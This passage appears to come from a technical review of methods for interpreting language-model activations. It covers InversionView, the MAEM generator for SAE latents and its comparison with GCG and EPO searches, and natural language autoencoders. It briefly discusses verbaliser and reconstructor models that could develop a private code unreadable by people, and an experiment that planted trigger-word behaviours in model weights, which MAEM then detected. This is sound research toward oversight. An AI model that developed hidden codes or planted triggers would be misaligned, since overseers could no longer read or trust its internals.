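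where Φ_h is the neuron's activation and the second term discourages extreme codes. The generator took over the job of the handmade regularisers, because most of what it can draw resembles a photograph. But each neuron still needed its own gradient ascent, over codes instead of pixels. The same procedure does not carry over directly to text, because the gradient cannot pass through a language model's choice of each token.

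Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, removed the search. They trained a small language model, the decoder, to read an activation z and write inputs that could have produced it. The aim is to sample from the set

{x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε}

where f(x) is the activation that input x produces, D is a distance and ε is a limit that the researcher chooses. The decoder's samples are only guesses, so the program runs each one through the original model and measures its distance from z.

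In one test, the original model counted how often a letter occurred in a string. Huang and colleagues took an activation from a string with three g's and looked for other strings that produced similar activations. Early in the first layer, strings with three g's and strings with four both did. After that layer's feed-forward network, only strings with three g's were similar enough to count as a match. In the next layer, strings with three of some other letter also matched, so the model had kept the count but lost most of the information about which letter it was counting.

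InversionView trains a decoder to reproduce the real input that produced a given activation. An SAE latent's direction has no corresponding input to reproduce, and the aim is to write a prompt that activates the latent as strongly as possible.

### How MAEM learns to write

De Schamphelaere and colleagues call their generator a maximally-activating example metamodel, or MAEM. They started from a copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B, and trained all its weights. They used a second, frozen copy to measure the activations.

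The generator's prompt contains a placeholder token. After the second layer, the program adds the direction v to the vector r at that token, scaled to the same length as r:

r′ = r + ‖r‖ v/‖v‖

Later layers can attend to this position while the model writes. The frozen copy then reads the finished text x, without the added direction, and the program computes the score

s(v, x) = max_t cos(v, h_t(x))

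where h_t(x) is the residual stream at token t after layer 42. This is an ordinary activation-maximisation score, and GCG or EPO could use it too. A search solves a separate problem for each direction:

max over x of s(v, x)

MAEM's training instead adjusts one set of weights θ to raise the average score over many directions and over the texts that the generator π_θ writes for them:

max over θ of E_v E_{x ~ π_θ(·|v)} [s(v, x)]

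A generator with unlimited capacity would do best by writing the highest-scoring text for each direction, which is the text a perfect search would return. A real generator has limited capacity, so it has to rely on patterns that carry over from one direction to another.

In the first of two training stages, the generator learns from 8 million pairs of directions and passages. Half the directions are activations from English web text, each paired with the passage that produced it. The other half come from an SAE with about 2 million latents, each paired with a passage that strongly activates the corresponding latent.

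The second stage is reinforcement learning. At each of 300 steps, the generator writes eight texts for each of 2,048 directions, and the frozen model scores them. If the eight texts for one direction average 0.60, the update makes a text that scored 0.75 more likely and one that scored 0.50 less likely. The reward is the score over the last 16 tokens, minus a small penalty for length. Unlike GCG, this procedure needs no gradient from the frozen model, so it avoids the errors in GCG's gradient estimate.

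The second stage seems to matter most for latents. *MAEMM cross-uplift arm acts_sae*, a model card for an earlier, smaller-scale version, reports that the normalised activation of held-out latents rose from 0.40 to 0.81 after 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The cosine for ordinary activations ended at 0.52, only slightly above the 0.48 that an earlier round of supervised training had reached. De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not compare the two stages with equal amounts of computation.

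### The comparison with GCG and EPO

The main test used 486 activations from web text that was not in MAEM's training data. The researchers ran GCG and EPO on only 64 of these activations because the searches were too slow to run on all of them.

They reported a centred cosine, computed after subtracting the average activation from both vectors. Activations in a model share a large common component that makes even unrelated texts look similar. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions.

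| Method | Mean centred cosine on the 64 targets |
|---|---|
| MAEM, best of eight texts | 0.81 |
| MAEM, average text | 0.75 |
| Best passage in 10 million tokens of web text | 0.56 |
| EPO | 0.40 |
| GCG | 0.39 |

The best of MAEM's eight texts beat both searches by 0.42. Even MAEM's average text did far better than either search, so the extra attempts do not explain the gap.

For one target, the original passage ended "to highlight the productive future R&D". One MAEM text recovered the subject and much of the phrasing, ending "illuminate the promising future R&D investments", and scored 0.89. EPO's best text contained "Ottawas future research agenda", which matched only the subject, and scored 0.45.

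Both searches also did worse than the corpus passages on at least 80% of the targets, although EPO had nearly always beaten such passages on the latents in ContextBench. The kind of target probably explains much of this difference. One word may be enough to activate a latent, but a complete activation reflects much of the preceding text, so the search has to find many tokens that work together. Half of MAEM's training was recovering text from activations like these.

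The searches also had some disadvantages. Each ran only once per target, starting from 32 random tokens, and earlier experiments had shown how much single runs vary. GCG tested 76,800 candidates, less than a third as many as in the original attacks. Both searches maximised the ordinary cosine, and the researchers centred the scores only afterwards. MAEM's reward was also uncentred, although the model received a centred input.

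The result may not hold for latents. De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not run GCG on latents in the final tests, and in an earlier run with a different version of MAEM and different latents, GCG reached higher cosines than MAEM. They do not consider that run comparable with the final results, but it is still unclear which method activates latents more strongly.

MAEM's clearest advantage over search is readability. Its texts were slightly more predictable to another language model, Gemma-4-31B, than the passages that produced the target activations. The reward includes no penalty for disfluent text, but MAEM starts as a language model that already writes fluently, and training did not destroy that ability.

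### How many targets repay the training

Generating 64 MAEM texts for one target took 3.35 seconds on an H200, a data-centre graphics card. GCG took 274.5 seconds per target, about 82 times as long, and EPO took 932 seconds, about 280 times as long. The MAEM figure excludes the time needed to score the texts, so the real ratios are somewhat smaller.

It also leaves out training. De Schamphelaere and colleagues do not give a training cost, but their settings allow a rough estimate:

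- **Supervised training.** Eight million examples of at most 192 tokens come to no more than 1.5 billion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a model with 27 billion weights needs up to 2.5 × 10^20 operations. At an assumed 4 × 10^14 operations per second, that is about 170 GPU-hours.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The generator wrote about 4.9 million texts. At the speed measured above, this takes 71 GPU-hours. Two of the eight cards did the writing, so if the other six were in use for just as long, the total is about 290 GPU-hours.

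Together these come to about 460 GPU-hours. The trained model then saves 271 seconds per target compared with GCG, or 929 compared with EPO, so the time saved exceeds the training time after about 6,000 or 1,800 targets respectively. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and it excludes collecting the data, training the SAE and any failed runs.

For a handful of neurons, a search therefore takes much less compute than training a generator. But for all 131,072 latents of a typical SAE, GCG would take about 10,000 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 580 for training MAEM and generating 64 texts per latent. Anyone studying layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B can download the trained generator and skip the training. Other models would probably need their own generators.

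Corpus search takes even less compute. The scan of 10 million tokens took under an hour for 512 targets, and the cosine it reached rose by about 0.025 each time the corpus doubled. If that trend continued, matching MAEM's best of eight would take about ten more doublings, or a scan of 10 billion tokens lasting around 900 GPU-hours. Nobody has tested whether the trend holds that far.

### Latents that MAEM activates and latents it misses

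De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested MAEM on 512 latents from an SAE not used in its training. It reached a success rate of 89% with eight attempts at each latent. Increasing this to 64 attempts helped only a little, and 33 latents (6.5%) stayed inactive in all of them.

Rare latents were the hardest to activate. In the rarest quarter, the best of eight texts succeeded 62% of the time, compared with at least 97% in each of the other three quarters. Failure rates also varied with the kind of pattern a latent responds to. In a larger sample of about 2,000 latents, MAEM failed on 1.6% of those that respond to a topic, 4.5% for a word, 25% for a position in a list or table, and 38% for a fixed template.

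Suitable text exists for these latents. When the researchers showed another language model 16 corpus passages for each latent, but not the direction, it wrote texts that activated 95% of the latents. MAEM activated 89% of the same latents. The direction alone may not reveal what structure the text needs. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect other methods that read a single direction will fail on the same latents, but have not tested this.

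After extra supervised training on corpus passages for the latents it had missed, MAEM could activate 26 more latents in the sample but could no longer activate 304 others.

Even when MAEM succeeds, its texts resemble one another. By one measure, a set of eight MAEM texts effectively contained 2.2 distinct texts, compared with 2.9 for the top corpus passages. The objective encourages this similarity because it rewards each text's score but not its difference from the others.

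The lack of variety makes it harder to work out what a latent responds to. For one latent that responds to reports of scientific findings, MAEM's four strongest texts were all close to "The analysis identified dozens of known compounds". A language model given these texts described the latent as a template about identifying compounds. Given corpus passages instead, it described words for discovery in general, such as "found" and "revealed". The same model then used each description to predict which new passages would activate the latent. It was right 62% of the time with the first description and 88% with the second, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

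This pattern held across the 512 latents. Descriptions based on MAEM's texts matched only 38% of the passages that activated the latent, compared with 71% for descriptions based on corpus passages. Choosing the 16 most varied of MAEM's 64 texts raised this match rate only to 40%. The MAEM-based descriptions correctly excluded 99% of the passages that did not activate the latent, compared with 91% for the corpus-based ones, so they were accurate but too narrow.

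The test favours corpus passages because the new passages came from similar web text and the corpus examples contained almost twice as many tokens as MAEM's. But a gap this large probably also reflects the lack of variety.

A reward for variety might help. *MAEMM*, the team's code for an earlier version, includes a bonus for texts that activate the same direction in different ways. The bonus increased diversity by about 11% and lowered the cosine by about 2%. It had to exclude garbled texts, because rewarding them caused training to collapse.

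### Checking a text and checking a description

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe an activation h in words instead of producing text that activates it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reward the model that writes the description z, the verbaliser, according to how closely a second model, the reconstructor R, can rebuild h from it:

−‖h − R(z)‖²

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) rescales both vectors to the same length, which turns the reward into −2(1 − cos(h, R(z))). Both MAEM and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can therefore use a cosine as the reward. MAEM gets the second vector by running the frozen model on the text, whereas an NLA gets it from a reconstructor trained alongside the verbaliser, so the verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a code that people cannot read.

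Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw signs of a private code in early experiments, where some runs produced garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. They prevented this by first training both models on ordinary summaries. In the finished NLAs, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a private code.

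Another shortcut is to copy the original text, and a good reconstruction can come largely from such copying. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a variant that reads the activations at 12 consecutive tokens. The longest word-for-word quotations in its descriptions averaged 11.2 tokens, against 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, still recovered 64% of the variation in the activations, against about 80% for the full variant.

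The reconstructor is also unreliable for checking individual statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true statements from descriptions worsened the reconstructions more than deleting false ones, but only on average. Running the original model on a description would not show whether the description is true either, because it would only show how the model represents that description.

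A forward pass measures how strongly a MAEM text activates a direction, but not whether the text correctly describes what the activation represents. De Schamphelaere and colleagues took the activation at the end of an unfinished sentence about the capital of the largest island nation. Seven of MAEM's eight texts mentioned Indonesia, the right country, while the NLA's texts suggested Australia or New Zealand. But the cosine in MAEM's texts peaked at the final word "at" and was close to zero at "Indonesia", and the NLA's texts reached similar cosines with the wrong countries. On a question about the country most famous for Carnival, seven of MAEM's eight texts included "Jamaica", while the NLA's texts all correctly named Brazil.

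A text can also be informative when its score is poor. The researchers made small changes to the model's weights so that a trigger word led it to write about an unrelated subject, such as "Norway" leading to "rage, hate, destroy". They then gave MAEM the direction that each change added to the residual stream. At least one of the planted words appeared in 85% of MAEM's texts, compared with 2% of the top corpus passages. Yet the best cosines averaged only 0.066, about what a corpus search finds for a random direction. Scoring these texts with a forward pass would have given no reason to trust them, and the researchers could confirm them only because they had planted the words.

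NLAs are better than MAEM at naming what a model has inferred but not yet written. On 92 factual prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such as the name of the island nation, the NLA named that step in 82% of cases and MAEM in 50%. The NLA's descriptions were about four times as long, but the NLA still reached 67% when the researchers cut them to 64 tokens.
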